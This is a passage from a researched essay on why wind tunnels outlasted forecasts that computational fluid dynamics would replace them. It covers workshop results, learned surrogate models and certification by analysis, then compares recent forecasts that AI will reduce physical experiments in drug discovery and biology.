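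Kraft makes the broader argument that test facilities also show whether a machine will keep working, while most success stories of simulation concern performance alone. No code in 2010 could establish that a turbine engine would survive its working life, restart at altitude or withstand a bird strike. He is right that these tests are hard to replace, but engineers run most of them in engine test cells and on structural rigs, so they do little to explain why aerodynamic wind tunnels stayed in use. The examples that do involve wind tunnels are icing and flutter, a vibration in which the air feeds energy into a flexing wing. Contributors to the Langley report wanted to keep NASA's icing and flutter tunnels, among others.

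Kraft also reports that flight tests of a new military aircraft uncover ten structural failures on average, and that repairing one can cost as much as $1 billion and delay a programme by a year or more. These failures went undetected in extensive simulation and a full campaign of ground tests, so they are evidence of gaps in wind-tunnel testing as well as in simulation.

### Cautious managers and a small bill

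Malik and Bushnell wrote of the people who run programmes that "risk is their mortal enemy". CFD specialists may estimate the risk of skipping a test, but managers decide based on their own perception of it. To persuade a manager, CFD has to be clearly better than the tunnel in at least one of quality, schedule, cost and risk, and no worse in the others.

Smithsonian magazine's *Model Behavior* describes how Sino Swearingen, which was developing a small twin-engine jet on a tight budget, skipped tunnel tests of the wing. During a flight test, an unexpected shock wave made a prototype uncontrollable in roll, and the company lost the aircraft and its pilot. Later tunnel tests revealed the problem and how to fix it. Honda, with more money, alternated between calculation and tunnel tests for its own light jet. Managers remember accidents like Sino Swearingen's, although one accident can't show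 how often skipping tunnel tests goes wrong.

Customers may matter as much. A maker of tunnel models told the magazine that nobody would buy an aeroplane that had never been in a tunnel, though his business depends on that being true. John Roncz, a freelance analyst who favours CFD, said that the purpose of a tunnel test is to convince management to carry on. If he is right, some tests would continue even when the results were already known.

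Some evidence suggests the caution was sensible. Kraft describes a 2001 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis that compared aircraft programmes from the 1960s to the 1990s. Engineers controlled the weight of their designs less well with each decade, which the author linked to designers having less experience. Realistic graphics gave some simulations more credibility than they deserved, and teams had taken shortcuts with the tunnel tests that should have supported them. The comparison can't show that software caused the decline, since the aircraft also became more complicated.

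Kraft argues that cutting wind tunnel tests would save little money. He puts a tunnel campaign for a twin-engine fighter at about 5 percent of the cost of testing and evaluation, which is "just a few percent" of development cost. If that means 4 percent, the campaign accounts for 0.2 percent of the programme's cost, and halving it would save 0.1 percent. Kraft says a few tenths, which is more than his own figures support. On a hypothetical $10 billion programme, eliminating tunnel tests would save $20 million, minus the cost of the calculations that replaced them. At the $1 million to $3 million a day that Kraft quotes for a major programme, a delay of one to three weeks would cancel the saving.

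Kraft's estimate of the share is lower than earlier ones. The Tennessee group estimated about 2 percent in 1977, and the National Research Council's figures for 1970s programmes give 1.5 percent. Kraft worked for a centre that ran tunnels, and a low estimate helps the case for keeping them. At 2 percent, the hypothetical programme would save up to $200 million, equal to the cost of two to seven months of delay, and a manager might well want that saving.

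Tunnel testing also takes time, which Kraft considers far more valuable than the money. He puts the national capacity at about 6,000 tunnel hours a year, so a 22,000-hour campaign takes between three and four years. Getting the same data in one year could be worth a great deal if the rest of the programme was waiting for it. The low cost of tunnel testing explains why nobody hurried to save money on it, but the technical obstacles better explain why nobody used computers to save those years.

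Wind tunnels stayed in use for different reasons in cruise and near stall. By 2009 designers trusted CFD for the cruise shape, but they kept a few tunnel tests because these were an inexpensive safeguard and were expected for certification. Near stall, designers relied on the tunnel because they had no reliable calculation, though one would have saved them months. The cruise tests could end through a change in rules or habits, without any progress in computing.

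Simulation was also more valuable early in design than as a replacement for late tests. Raj writes that designers commit up to 70 percent of an aircraft's lifetime cost before preliminary design begins, while the conceptual stage gets only 1 or 2 percent of the resources. A better calculation at that stage can change the whole aircraft, but it doesn't replace tunnel tests because there is no detailed shape to test yet.

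The weak incentive probably slowed the technical work too, since few sponsors will pay for decades of turbulence research to save a fraction of a percent of a programme's cost. Malik and Bushnell describe a steady decline in support for CFD research at NASA's aeronautics centres. Langley once had many branches working on algorithms, but by the time of the study only a small part of one branch still did. In 2003 Langley closed an institute that had specialised in algorithms and turbulence.

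### What the NASA experts expected

Seventeen experts contributed to Malik and Bushnell's report by email over a few weeks in 2009, and all could read each other's replies. The editors merged the replies and reconciled the differences they could, so the report doesn't show who held which view. Each contributor could withdraw from authorship, but none did.

The report divides the replacement of wind tunnels by CFD into four stages. In the first, CFD explores a few conditions where the team expects trouble. In the second, it complements the tunnel, and in the third it becomes the main source of data, with the tunnel as an independent check. In the fourth, a programme stops using the tunnel entirely. The consensus was that aircraft makers would stay in the third stage for a long time unless the government forced them out by closing tunnels they were still using. Because military programmes tolerate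 more risk, contributors expected some of them to reach the fourth stage before commercial ones.

The report contains two positions on whether CFD will eventually replace the wind tunnel. Its summary opens with the expectation that it will, and an appendix describes the question as "not if but when", suggesting three to five decades if two are not enough. Elsewhere, the team does not expect tunnel testing to end within 20 years, and some argue that a design will always need some prototype testing to expose its flaws. Both groups could accept the 20-year statement, which may be why everyone signed the report.

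The contributors also disagreed about the importance of faster computers. Some called speed the least important factor in when modelling would change the need for tests, and ranked company organisation and engineers' skills above hardware and software. Other passages give hardware a great deal of weight, and one idea is that quantum computers could make most physical testing unnecessary. The editors themselves call this idea speculative.

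The report concludes that if research produced an accurate turbulence model for complex flows, 10 to 20 years of faster computers might let CFD largely replace tunnels for flight conditions other than cruise. Without such a model, designers would have to wait several more decades, or for quantum computing, to resolve the eddies directly. This forecast is more careful than the 1975 one because it identifies a scientific result that is needed as well as faster computers. It still leaves out the cost of change and the habits of managers, which other parts of the report treat as serious obstacles.

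### What the 1975 authors could have foreseen

Chapman and his co-authors knew about the turbulence problem, since he regarded RANS as a young method, but in 1975 they could hardly have known how much computation LES would need. Even in 1979 Chapman, a leading expert on the subject, expected LES of a complete aircraft to be possible during the 1990s. He estimated in a lecture that year that a wing at a Reynolds number of 10 million would need 800 million grid points. Spalart's 1997 estimate was about 125 times higher.

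By 1975, it was partly clear that designers would need more data. The F-16 prototype, which first flew in 1974, already had electronic flight controls, and the argument for computers rested on each new aircraft needing more testing than the last. In the forecast, that growth was a burden that would drive designers to computers. But under the break-even formula, the more data points a designer wants from one model, the more economical the tunnel is, until computed points become cheaper than measured ones.

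Validation, certification and caution were already normal in the aircraft industry in 1975. Manufacturers had long had to satisfy the authorities, and they bought tunnel tests as insurance. The National Research Council committee, which included Chapman, described this clearly only in 1983, after asking designers what the tests were for. People could also have known in 1975 that tunnel testing cost little compared with a whole aircraft, because the programmes behind the 1.5 and 2 percent estimates were under way or complete. Anyone who compared the two costs would have seen that cheaper data alone gave designers little reason to switch.

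The fall in the number of new aircraft was harder to predict, although it had begun before 1975. A young engineer in the 1950s might have worked on six to twelve designs over a career. If new programmes had remained that common, companies could have compared the codes' results with wind tunnel and flight data on one aircraft after another. By 2010 new designs were rare, and each was too expensive to risk on an untried method.

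## Simulation, learned models and wind tunnels, 2010 to 2026

In 2009, while seventeen experts discussed by email how far simulation could replace NASA's test facilities, a new Formula One team, Virgin Racing, was designing a car without a wind tunnel. Its first two seasons were a rare public test of designing with CFD alone.

### A racing team gives up the tunnel

Virgin launched its car, the VR-01, in February 2010. Every Formula One team used simulation by then, but according to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010), the others had always combined it with tunnel tests of scale models. Nick Wirth, whose company designed the car, had some grounds for relying on simulation. In Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?*, he described developing a sports car for Honda in 2008, partly in a tunnel and partly by CFD. He said the car performed better on the track than the tunnel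 tests had predicted, and about as well as CFD had predicted. One part looked disappointing in the tunnel but excellent in CFD, and the drivers' reactions matched the CFD result. Wirth wouldn't say what the part was, and his company's business depended on CFD.

Virgin also had a small budget for 2010, €45 million, or about £37.6 million. Wirth said that even midfield teams spent £10 million to £15 million on their tunnel programmes, equal to 27 to 40 percent of Virgin's budget. A front wing model cost about £15,000, and the top teams tested hundreds. In *Virgin to rely on CFD again* (2010), the team principal, John Booth, said that one upgrade during the season would have cost six to eight times as much by conventional means. A team member, apparently Booth, predicted in AutoRacing1's *Virgin to rely just on CFD again* that wind tunnels "will be a thing of the past" and that a rival's new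 one would be redundant before it was finished.

Virgin came last of the twelve teams in 2010. AIwire's *Virgin’s CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011) lists a fuel tank that was too small among the car's problems. Wirth expected a better second season, because his IndyCar programme had won one of 16 races in its first year and 12 of 17 in its second. But in the first six races of 2011, Virgin never started higher than the tenth row. The team then ended its relationship with Wirth's company, though its chief executive, Andy Webb, denied in AutoRacing1's *Virgin and Wirth part company* that the CFD approach had failed. Autosport's *Pat Symonds reckons 2011 Virgin was a much better car* reported that, for its next car, the team went back to wind tunnels and began working with McLaren.

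Virgin was new and short of money, so its two bad seasons don't show that CFD was to blame. Pitpass' *CFD Clearly It Wasnt Wirth It* said that blaming CFD was perhaps too simple, since nobody knows what the same designers would have produced with a tunnel. The best evidence against the method comes from Pat Symonds, an engineer who became a consultant to the team. He told Autosport that the 2011 car was close to the norm in slow corners but poor in fast ones, where aerodynamic forces matter most. This suggests the aerodynamics were at fault, although a small staff could also have produced poor aerodynamics with a tunnel. Symonds wasn't neutral, since he had doubted in 2010 that CFD was ready to replace tunnels.

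Formula One was also an unfavourable place to try this. Motor Sport gives the limits on tunnel testing as a 60 percent model and a speed of about 100 mph, which makes the Reynolds number a third of that for a full-size car at 180 mph. For the model airliner wing in the first section, it was a sixteenth of the full-scale value. Simulating at full scale therefore has less advantage over the tunnel for a racing car. The car's exposed wheels also leave broad, turbulent wakes, which RANS predicts badly. Wirth called the step from sports cars with covered wheels to open-wheel racing "monumental".

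### RANS at cruise

Simulation works much better for an airliner in cruise, because nearly all of the flow stays attached. At the sixth drag prediction workshop, in 2016, participants submitted 54 sets of results for the Common Research Model, a public airliner shape from NASA. *Applied Computational Aerodynamics* (Raj, 2025) reports that the spread in total drag was less than 10 counts. The standard deviation can be at most half the full spread, so if the 10 counts cover all 54 sets, it was at most 5 counts, compared with 35 among the core group of codes at the first workshop in 2001. Participants also predicted the extra drag of the engine housings to within the uncertainty of the tunnel data. Designers usually need such differences between shapes more than the total drag.

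Ten counts is still a large error for a manufacturer. Raj cites a mid-1990s design study of a supersonic airliner in which overestimating cruise drag by two counts raised the take-off weight by more than 7 percent. More than half of that aircraft's weight was fuel, so the increase for an ordinary airliner would be smaller.

Tunnels aren't reliably accurate to one count either. For the C-141, a military transport of the early 1960s, engineers used tunnel data to predict total drag within one count of the flight value, but only by luck. They had underestimated the drag from friction and shape by about eight counts and overestimated the drag from shock waves by enough to cancel the error. In 1997 a Defense Department team asked whether better tunnel techniques combined with CFD would have improved the prediction. It concluded that they would have removed only the shock-wave error, leaving the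 estimate 3.5 percent too low, which would have added $688 million to the fleet's fuel bill. A better method can therefore look worse when engineers first compare it with flight.

RANS becomes less accurate as soon as the wing leaves cruise. The organisers of the seventh drag workshop, in 2022, asked participants to raise the angle of attack in quarter-degree steps up to 4.25 degrees, to reach the point where shocks make the flow separate. Those of the sixth had already asked whether ordinary RANS was adequate at that point. Carl Ollivier-Gooch compared 70 sets of results from two earlier workshops and found that the grid and the choice of program affected the answer about as much as the turbulence model did. Raj calls the analysis crude because each group contained few results.

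The 1975 forecast came true most fully, though late, for RANS at cruise. Its third claim was that programs would calculate viscous flow around whole aircraft accurately enough for design. Raj writes that by 2000 engineers could complete such a calculation in 24 hours. He puts the fastest computers of that year at about 10 trillion operations per second, four times the 2.5 trillion that the forecast required if its figure was based on ILLIAC IV's design speed. The forecast's estimate of the speed that RANS needed may therefore have been fairly good. But at 24 hours each, the 6,000 data points for one configuration would have taken more than 16 years to calculate one after another, so RANS was far from being a designer's principal source of data.

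### Large eddy simulation near stall

The largest change since 2010 has been in predicting maximum lift, where RANS is weakest. Most groups working on it use wall-modelled LES, which relies on a formula for the thin layer at the wall. Raj reproduces Choi and Moin's estimates of the grid sizes needed for a simple wing without separation. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, wall-modelled LES needs about 820 million points, and LES that resolves the wall layer needs 7.8 billion. At 100 million, the figures are 9 billion and about 600 billion. The formula therefore reduces the grid by a factor of about 9 at the lower Reynolds number and 66 at the higher.

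By coincidence, 820 million grid points is almost exactly what Chapman estimated in 1979 for a wing at that Reynolds number. At the fourth High Lift Prediction Workshop in January 2022, groups were using grids of that size for a detailed airliner shape. Aerospace America reported that several of them predicted its maximum lift accurately with between 100 million and 2 billion points or their equivalent.

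Hardware was one reason. Ashton, Batten and colleagues (2024) say in *Hybrid RANS/LES TFG* that ordinary processors and graphics processors have become faster over the past decade, and that the average engineer can now use more of them. Graphics processors do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, as ILLIAC IV did. Ashton worked at the time for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing time, but the growth in grid sizes supports his account.

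The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, gives the best recent figures. Participants calculated the flow over the high-lift version of the Common Research Model at Mach 0.2 and a Reynolds number of 5.9 million, and the organisers added one component at a time. The workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) defines scatter as $2\sqrt{3}$ times the standard deviation of the results. The table gives the scatter in the lift coefficient.

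| Configuration | RANS, low angle | Wall-modelled LES, low angle | RANS, near maximum lift | Wall-modelled LES, near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, body and slat (a movable front edge) | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| With flaps | 0.077 | 0.148 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| With flaps and engine housings | 0.097 | 0.167 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

If such a wing has a maximum lift coefficient of about 2.5 with its high-lift devices extended, the LES results lie within about 4 percent of their midpoint and the RANS results within 9 to 13 percent of theirs. A designer would learn little about the landing speed from one RANS result chosen at random. Lift coefficients from hybrids of RANS and LES scattered by 0.06 to 0.19 near maximum lift.

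LES did worse than RANS at low angles of attack with the flaps extended. Some LES groups overestimated the lift there, and about half of them overestimated how well the flow stayed attached to the flaps. A company calculating the flow across the whole range of landing angles would need both methods and a rule for switching between them.

The organisers also set a simpler problem, a wing and body without flaps, at an angle close to stall. RANS programs with the same turbulence model agreed on the lift coefficient to within 0.004. The LES results varied by 0.1 and clustered around 1.02 and 1.08, mainly because the programs calculated different amounts of separation along the back of the wing. The organisers would expect two wind tunnels to agree to within 0.01. But the measurements they had planned for this case weren't available, so nobody could say whether the RANS programs had agreed on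 the right answer.

Some of the trouble came from the slat at the front of the wing, where the boundary layer starts smooth and then turns turbulent. Many LES programs treated it as turbulent everywhere. Groups that added a test for where the change occurs came much closer to the measured maximum lift. The organisers still doubted that this method could predict an unknown case. They also noted that scatter persisted over time and was no smaller for simpler shapes.

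*The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among specialists at a NASA workshop in Virginia in May 2025. NASA had set its researchers the goal of predicting maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests do, which they interpreted as within 5 percent. The participants agreed that they had made significant progress. The most serious gap they listed was that nobody had yet shown a true prediction for a different high-lift aircraft, one whose measurements researchers had not already used to check their codes.

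Groups had also worked together for a year before the high-lift workshop, sharing ideas and correcting one another's mistakes. Coleman and colleagues say this greatly sped up learning but meant the results were neither independent nor blind. The LES programs may therefore give similar results partly because their users had agreed on how to set them up, and building the grid still takes an expert.

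Another limit is the workshop's Reynolds number of 5.9 million, which suits comparison with a tunnel model but is well below the 19 million of the landing airliner in the first section. Wall-modelled LES needs grid points roughly in proportion to the Reynolds number, so the flight case takes about three times as many. It may be easier in one respect, because at the higher Reynolds number the boundary layer turns turbulent very near the front edge and the exact place may matter less.

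LES near stall still falls short of the 1975 forecast. Coleman and colleagues say that industry can't yet use it as a general-purpose design tool, and that optimising a shape with it isn't possible. Companies do use it to investigate particular problems that appear in flight, and are beginning to see a return on their investment.

### Learned models

A learned surrogate model tries to avoid the cost of all these calculations. Engineers first simulate, or measure, the flow around many shapes. They then adjust the parameters of a neural network, or of some other flexible formula, until it reproduces the results. In symbols, they choose the parameters $\theta$ that make

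$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| f_\theta(s_i, c_i) - y_i \right\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th shape, $c_i$ its speed and attitude, and $y_i$ the simulated forces or pressures. After this training, the model can estimate the result for a new shape in a second or less, without solving any flow equations.

How much computing a learned model saves depends on how often engineers use it. If training requires 500 simulations, a designer who needs 120 data points on one wing would do less computing by running 120 simulations directly. A company that compares thousands of similar wings, or fills in the force tables for a flight control system, can save many times the computing used for training.

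The training data limit a learned model's accuracy. A model trained on RANS results learns to reproduce them, including their errors near stall, and more training only makes the match closer. LES would provide better examples, but each one takes far more computation. Aircraft companies also hold large archives of tunnel measurements, which cover many speeds and attitudes but few shapes.

An unfamiliar shape causes a different problem. Suppose engineers train a model on a wing at angles of attack between 0 and 10 degrees, where the lift coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree. The model will predict lift very well at other angles within that range. At 16 degrees, it may well continue the line and predict 1.6, because its training data contained no stall, although the real wing stalls at 13 degrees and has a coefficient of 1.2 at 16. In the same way, a model trained on wings with rounded front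 edges has no examples of the vortices that form on a sharp one.

Simulating every possibility in advance is expensive. If ten numbers describe a wing and the engineers want three values of each, they need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, simulations at a single speed and attitude. At $20 to $200 each, the prices assumed in the previous section, that is $1.2 million to $11.8 million. Forces usually change smoothly with shape, so a model can be trained on far fewer simulations, but only for the region where they do. A model's reported error therefore depends heavily on the test cases. If researchers set aside a random tenth of their shapes for testing, every test shape closely resembles some of the training shapes. A designer with a new kind of aircraft needs to know the error on shapes unlike those in the training data.

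Researchers also put learned components inside ordinary simulations, which still solve the flow equations. *Numerical Simulation of Three-dimensional High-Lift Configurations Using Data-Driven Turbulence Model* (2025) uses machine learning to correct the turbulence model in RANS. After testing it on another high-lift shape, the researchers chose the Common Research Model because it had a more complex geometry and a higher Reynolds number, and differed more from the training data. These differences make it a suitable test for the problem described above.

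*General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) replaces the formula at the wall in LES with a learned model. It compares the lift, drag and pitching moment predicted by the learned model and a standard one over a range of angles, using the workshop's configuration with slats and flaps but no engine housings. It concludes that wall-modelling errors from outside the learned model probably dominated this case. If so, improving the learned part further would not have helped much.

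At the 2025 NASA workshop, some participants recommended using machine learning to learn more from large sets of LES results. Others replied that machine learning typically needs data from many configurations, while researchers had simulated only a few versions of the high-lift model, at a handful of angles and Reynolds numbers. A surrogate model for stall would need much more varied data. Participants also complained that the methods lacked mathematical rigour and that few aerospace engineers had the expertise to judge them.

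Their suggestion that AI could set up the geometry, grid and method for an ordinary simulation avoids most of these difficulties. A mistake in the setup would still matter, but engineers could check the grid and rerun the case. Automating the setup would also save engineers some time, which faster computers don't, as Malik and Bushnell pointed out.

AI affects aerodynamics through the computer market too. Coleman and colleagues record the view that AI drives the development of the fastest computers and that CFD has no influence on it. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, so future graphics processors may no longer handle high-precision arithmetic efficiently. Rounding errors can accumulate in a flow simulation that takes millions of time steps, and programmers may have to rewrite the code to use high precision only where necessary. Manufacturers had little interest in large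 scientific machines in 1983, and although they now improve their fastest computers quickly, they do so for customers with different needs.

### Certification by computed evidence

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show regulators that the aircraft meets safety rules, and much of the evidence comes from flight tests. Under certification by analysis, the maker would submit calculations in place of some tests. A 2021 NASA-sponsored study set out how this might work by 2040.

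Maximum lift is an obvious place to begin because it determines the stall speed,

$$V_s = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S\,C_{L,\max}}}$$

where $W$ is the aircraft's weight. If the real maximum lift coefficient is 5 percent lower than the calculated one, the stall speed is 2.6 percent higher. For an airliner that lands at 70 m/s and keeps the same margin above stall, this means landing about 1.8 m/s faster. Its stopping distance, which grows roughly with the square of the speed, increases by about 5 percent.

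Even if simulations met the 5 percent goal on one well-studied model, certification by analysis would still be a long way off, because regulators need accurate results for real aircraft under a wide range of flight conditions. The participants in 2025 said that researchers still had to add the effects of sideslip, icing, engine failure and flight close to the ground. They also reported little work on how a wing bends under load during high-lift flight, and much uncertainty about the roughness of its surface. Some thought that certification by analysis was very far away because aircraft makers still met aerodynamic surprises in flight tests. Such surprises also occur after a full wind tunnel campaign, so a regulator who accepted calculations alone would give up one of two imperfect checks.

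### The tunnels that remain

The number of American wind tunnels fell sharply as simulation spread. In about 2018, Aerospace America cited a count by Lockheed Martin researchers of 120 in operation in 1985 and 61 in 2009. NASA had mothballed about 60 over several decades. It still ran 14 that it considered critical, at about $100 million a year, and 20 smaller ones.

NASA also began a study of whether simulation could replace a supersonic tunnel at Langley that it planned to dismantle in 2022. The study, expected to take about five years, would compare the tunnel's data with calculations for four vehicles flying at Mach 2.6 to 6, including a hypersonic aircraft and a capsule firing its rockets to slow down, as if landing on Mars. David Schuster of NASA said that if CFD was ready to take over at any speed, it was in this range. The engineers worried that an unforeseen problem might arise later,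 for which they would have neither the tunnel nor a calculation they trusted.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it would replace its 79-year-old wind tunnel with a new one for $18 million. Mark Drela, who ran the old tunnel, said engineers could not compute many things "with sufficient confidence".

Military aircraft do not appear to need less wind tunnel testing than they used to. Raj puts the F-22 at more than 40,000 tunnel hours and the F-35 at more than 48,000 since 2002, at 18 facilities around the world. These totals are about twice Kraft's figure of 22,000 hours for a major aircraft, perhaps because Raj includes tests after the first flight or counts hours differently. But his figures, like Kraft's, show no decline in testing, since the F-35 needed at least as much as the F-22 and perhaps a fifth more.

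Simulation now also creates demand for wind-tunnel tests, as the 1983 committee expected. The organisers of the 2024 high-lift workshop used measurements from large low-speed tunnels in France and Britain. Participants at NASA's 2025 workshop expected several more years of tests on the same model. Three studies presented there used data from the National Transonic Facility, NASA's cold, high-pressure tunnel, to work out how to include tunnel walls in a calculation.

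### What specialists expected in 2024 and 2025

Richard Wahls of NASA, who joined Langley in 1989 to help customers use the National Transonic Facility, received an award for applied aerodynamics in 2025. Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools for Safe, Efficient Aircraft* (2025) quotes him as saying that computations "are not mature enough to eliminate the need for wind tunnels". He expects the need to last "for a long, long time". He also said that confidence in simulation had increased a lot in the previous five or six years, and that designers now need fewer physical models. Wahls spent much of his career at a tunnel and might be expected to defend it, but he also helped organise the first drag workshops.

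Raj's view carries more weight because he spent his career writing and promoting flow codes. In 2025 he wrote that RANS is unlikely to be fully effective for complex flows "anytime soon, if ever". By "effective" he means that engineers get results they can trust, on time and within budget. He expects LES to offer a promising alternative in about 2050, and direct numerical simulation to do so in about 2080. Until then he recommends planning tunnel tests and RANS calculations together, an approach he first proposed in 2002.

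Raj's date of 2050 is much later than 2022, when groups were already predicting maximum lift by LES, mostly because it refers to a more demanding calculation. The estimates he reproduces assume 100 billion grid points for a transport wing, the number LES needs to resolve the layer at the wall, while the workshop groups used a fiftieth of that or less. He also requires calculations to be on time and on budget, which they aren't yet if each case needs an expert and a large computer. If learned or improved wall models prove reliable on new aircraft, his date could turn out to be too late.

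Neither man predicts, as Virgin Racing did, that tunnels will soon be redundant. Raj's one hope for a much faster change is quantum computing. A quantum computer with $N$ qubits, its basic units of storage, can hold $2^N$ values at once, and he suggests that 57 qubits might be enough to simulate every eddy around an aircraft. But he also estimates that the grid would need more than $10^{20}$ points, and storing one value for each would take at least 67 qubits. Reading the answer is harder than storing it, since one measurement of $N$ qubits yields only $N$ bits. Raj's figures come from the founder of a company that sells quantum software for engineering. The specialists at NASA's 2025 workshop did not expect quantum computers to transform this kind of simulation soon.

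## Forecasts that AI will remove the need for physical experiments

The closest modern counterparts to the 1975 forecast are in biology and medicine. Drug companies run long series of physical experiments on proteins, cells, animals and finally people. Since 2023, several prominent people in AI have predicted that computers will take over much of this work or greatly speed it up. As in 1975, some of the forecasters also build the systems they expect to bring about the change.

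### Four forecasts about biology

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021. Earlier that year DeepMind had published AlphaFold2, a learned model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*, an interview with Dunn about two years after the company started, Hassabis said its thesis was that drug discovery could do "most of the research in silico and leave the wet lab stuff to validation". (In silico means on a computer, and a wet lab handles real chemicals and cells.) He hoped to cut time and cost by perhaps a factor of ten, and to have drug candidates in clinical trials within three to five years. In September 2025 he went further in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*,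 saying he would like to see that reduction happen in "the next couple of years".

In the longer term, he hopes for a virtual cell, a program that would predict how a living cell responds to a drug before anyone tries it. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes him as saying this is "maybe ten years away".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which safety tests a company must do before giving a new drug to people, and most of these tests have involved animals. In April 2025 the agency announced that it aimed to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years, according to The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?*

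The broadest forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, counted from when such AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. He expected that experiments would still be needed, and that the AI would act as a "virtual biologist", designing them and running them through laboratory robots or human assistants. He also expected the speed of physical processes to limit progress, since cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials on people take years. For that reason he was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

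Like the 1975 authors, they all hedged. "I'd like to see" and "will aim to" express a wish and an intention, which are hard to prove wrong.

Isomorphic is the only one of the four with a result to check so far. The headline of PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO* forecast that AI-designed drugs would reach clinical trials in 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic had yet to put a drug into trials, though competitors such as Insilico had candidates in trials in China. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told the magazine that it was "humbling when rubber meets the road". Hassabis's window of three to five years was still open.

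### A cell has no Navier–Stokes equations

The 1975 forecast relied on equations that nobody disputed, and the difficulty was the amount of computation needed to solve them. Biologists have no comparable equations for a cell. Quantum mechanics governs every atom in it, but a calculation at that level is far less feasible than resolving every eddy around an airliner. Hassabis told Dunn that it was very hard to imagine describing a cell with a few equations. He sees this as a reason to use AI, because a model can learn from examples without being given the equations that a simulation needs.

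AlphaFold2 is good evidence for Amodei's view. Scientists had spent decades modelling the physical forces that fold a protein, and Amodei points out that AlphaFold solved the problem much more effectively. So a computer can sometimes replace an experiment even when the governing equations take too much computation to solve, which the history of CFD might have led one to doubt.

AlphaFold2 needed measurements. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes its strength to a narrow, specialised body of data that scientists had collected over decades. The data are protein shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and laboratories found most of these shapes by passing X-rays through crystals. Von Neumann had described a flow experiment as a substitute for a calculation from an unquestioned theory. AlphaFold2 instead substitutes a calculation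 for an experiment, and it can do so only because people had already run so many experiments.

No archive of that quality exists for most of the other things a drug designer wants to know, such as whether a drug will reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and do little harm elsewhere. Hassabis said that predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound would take completely new technology, and that Isomorphic needed another half-dozen big breakthroughs. He also told PYMNTS that AlphaFold2 predicts a static shape, while real proteins move.

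A virtual cell would need far more data. Amodei, who once worked on measuring the proteins in cells, writes that a shortage of clear data hampers biology more than a shortage of data overall. A large table of protein measurements may omit the type of cell each protein came from, its location in the cell, and the stage of the cell's life.

The number of possible checks is also enormous. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. To learn what happens when each one is switched off, a laboratory needs 20,000 experiments on a single type of cell. To learn what happens with every pair, it needs

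$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 19{,}999}{2} \approx 200 \text{ million}$$

Researchers would have to train the model on a small part of the gene combinations and rely on its predictions for the rest. Whether they could depends on how often two genes together have an effect that neither has alone. A learned model of a wing has the same trouble predicting stall if its training data stop at a ten-degree angle of attack.

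### Whether cheaper predictions mean fewer tests

The longest record so far of AI prediction alongside experiment comes from protein structures. The Protein Data Bank passed 200,000 experimental structures in January 2023, eighteen months after DeepMind published AlphaFold2, and laboratories were adding more than 10,000 a year both before and after. Yearly additions did not fall in those first years, though they should have if predictions had simply replaced measurements.

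This is weaker evidence than it looks. Electron microscopes that image frozen proteins improved greatly over the same period, making many difficult structures easier to measure, and this would have raised the total anyway. Laboratories may also have moved from easy proteins to harder ones. A count of tunnel hours would likewise not have shown that Boeing had moved to testing fewer wings.

Sometimes the budget fixes the number of tests. In February 2026 Jonah Cool of Anthropic described to Fortune (2026) a scientist who wants to do 100 experiments, has money for ten, and asks an AI to help choose. The AI's prediction makes the ten experiments more useful but does not reduce their number. Similarly, when wind tunnels became more productive, aircraft programmes bought as many hours as before.

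Protein design allows a rough calculation. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, which is how many modern drugs work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic puts the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent. If each design works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of designs a laboratory must test for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is

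$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

That is 29 designs at 10 percent and 19 at 15 percent. If better software raised the rate to 50 percent, five would be enough. Tests per target would fall by a factor of four to six, and the total would fall too unless scientists went after at least that many more targets. (Designs from one program tend to fail for the same reason, so the true numbers are probably higher.)

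Anthropic's next step suggests that cheaper design encourages testing. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, its AI model, Claude, designed binders for 15 targets, and two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* that Claude had made more than 30 of the models used in such work about four times faster on average. If the price of computing stayed the same, that would cut a $10,000 bill to about $2,500. The same post announced a design competition that would pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. The competition is partly publicity and may happen only once, but it would add thousands of physical tests, each of which still takes weeks.

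### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

Amodei's "virtual biologist" had a partial first public trial that same month. On 23 September, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. They occur in large viruses that infect bacteria, next to a row of short repeating sequences. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

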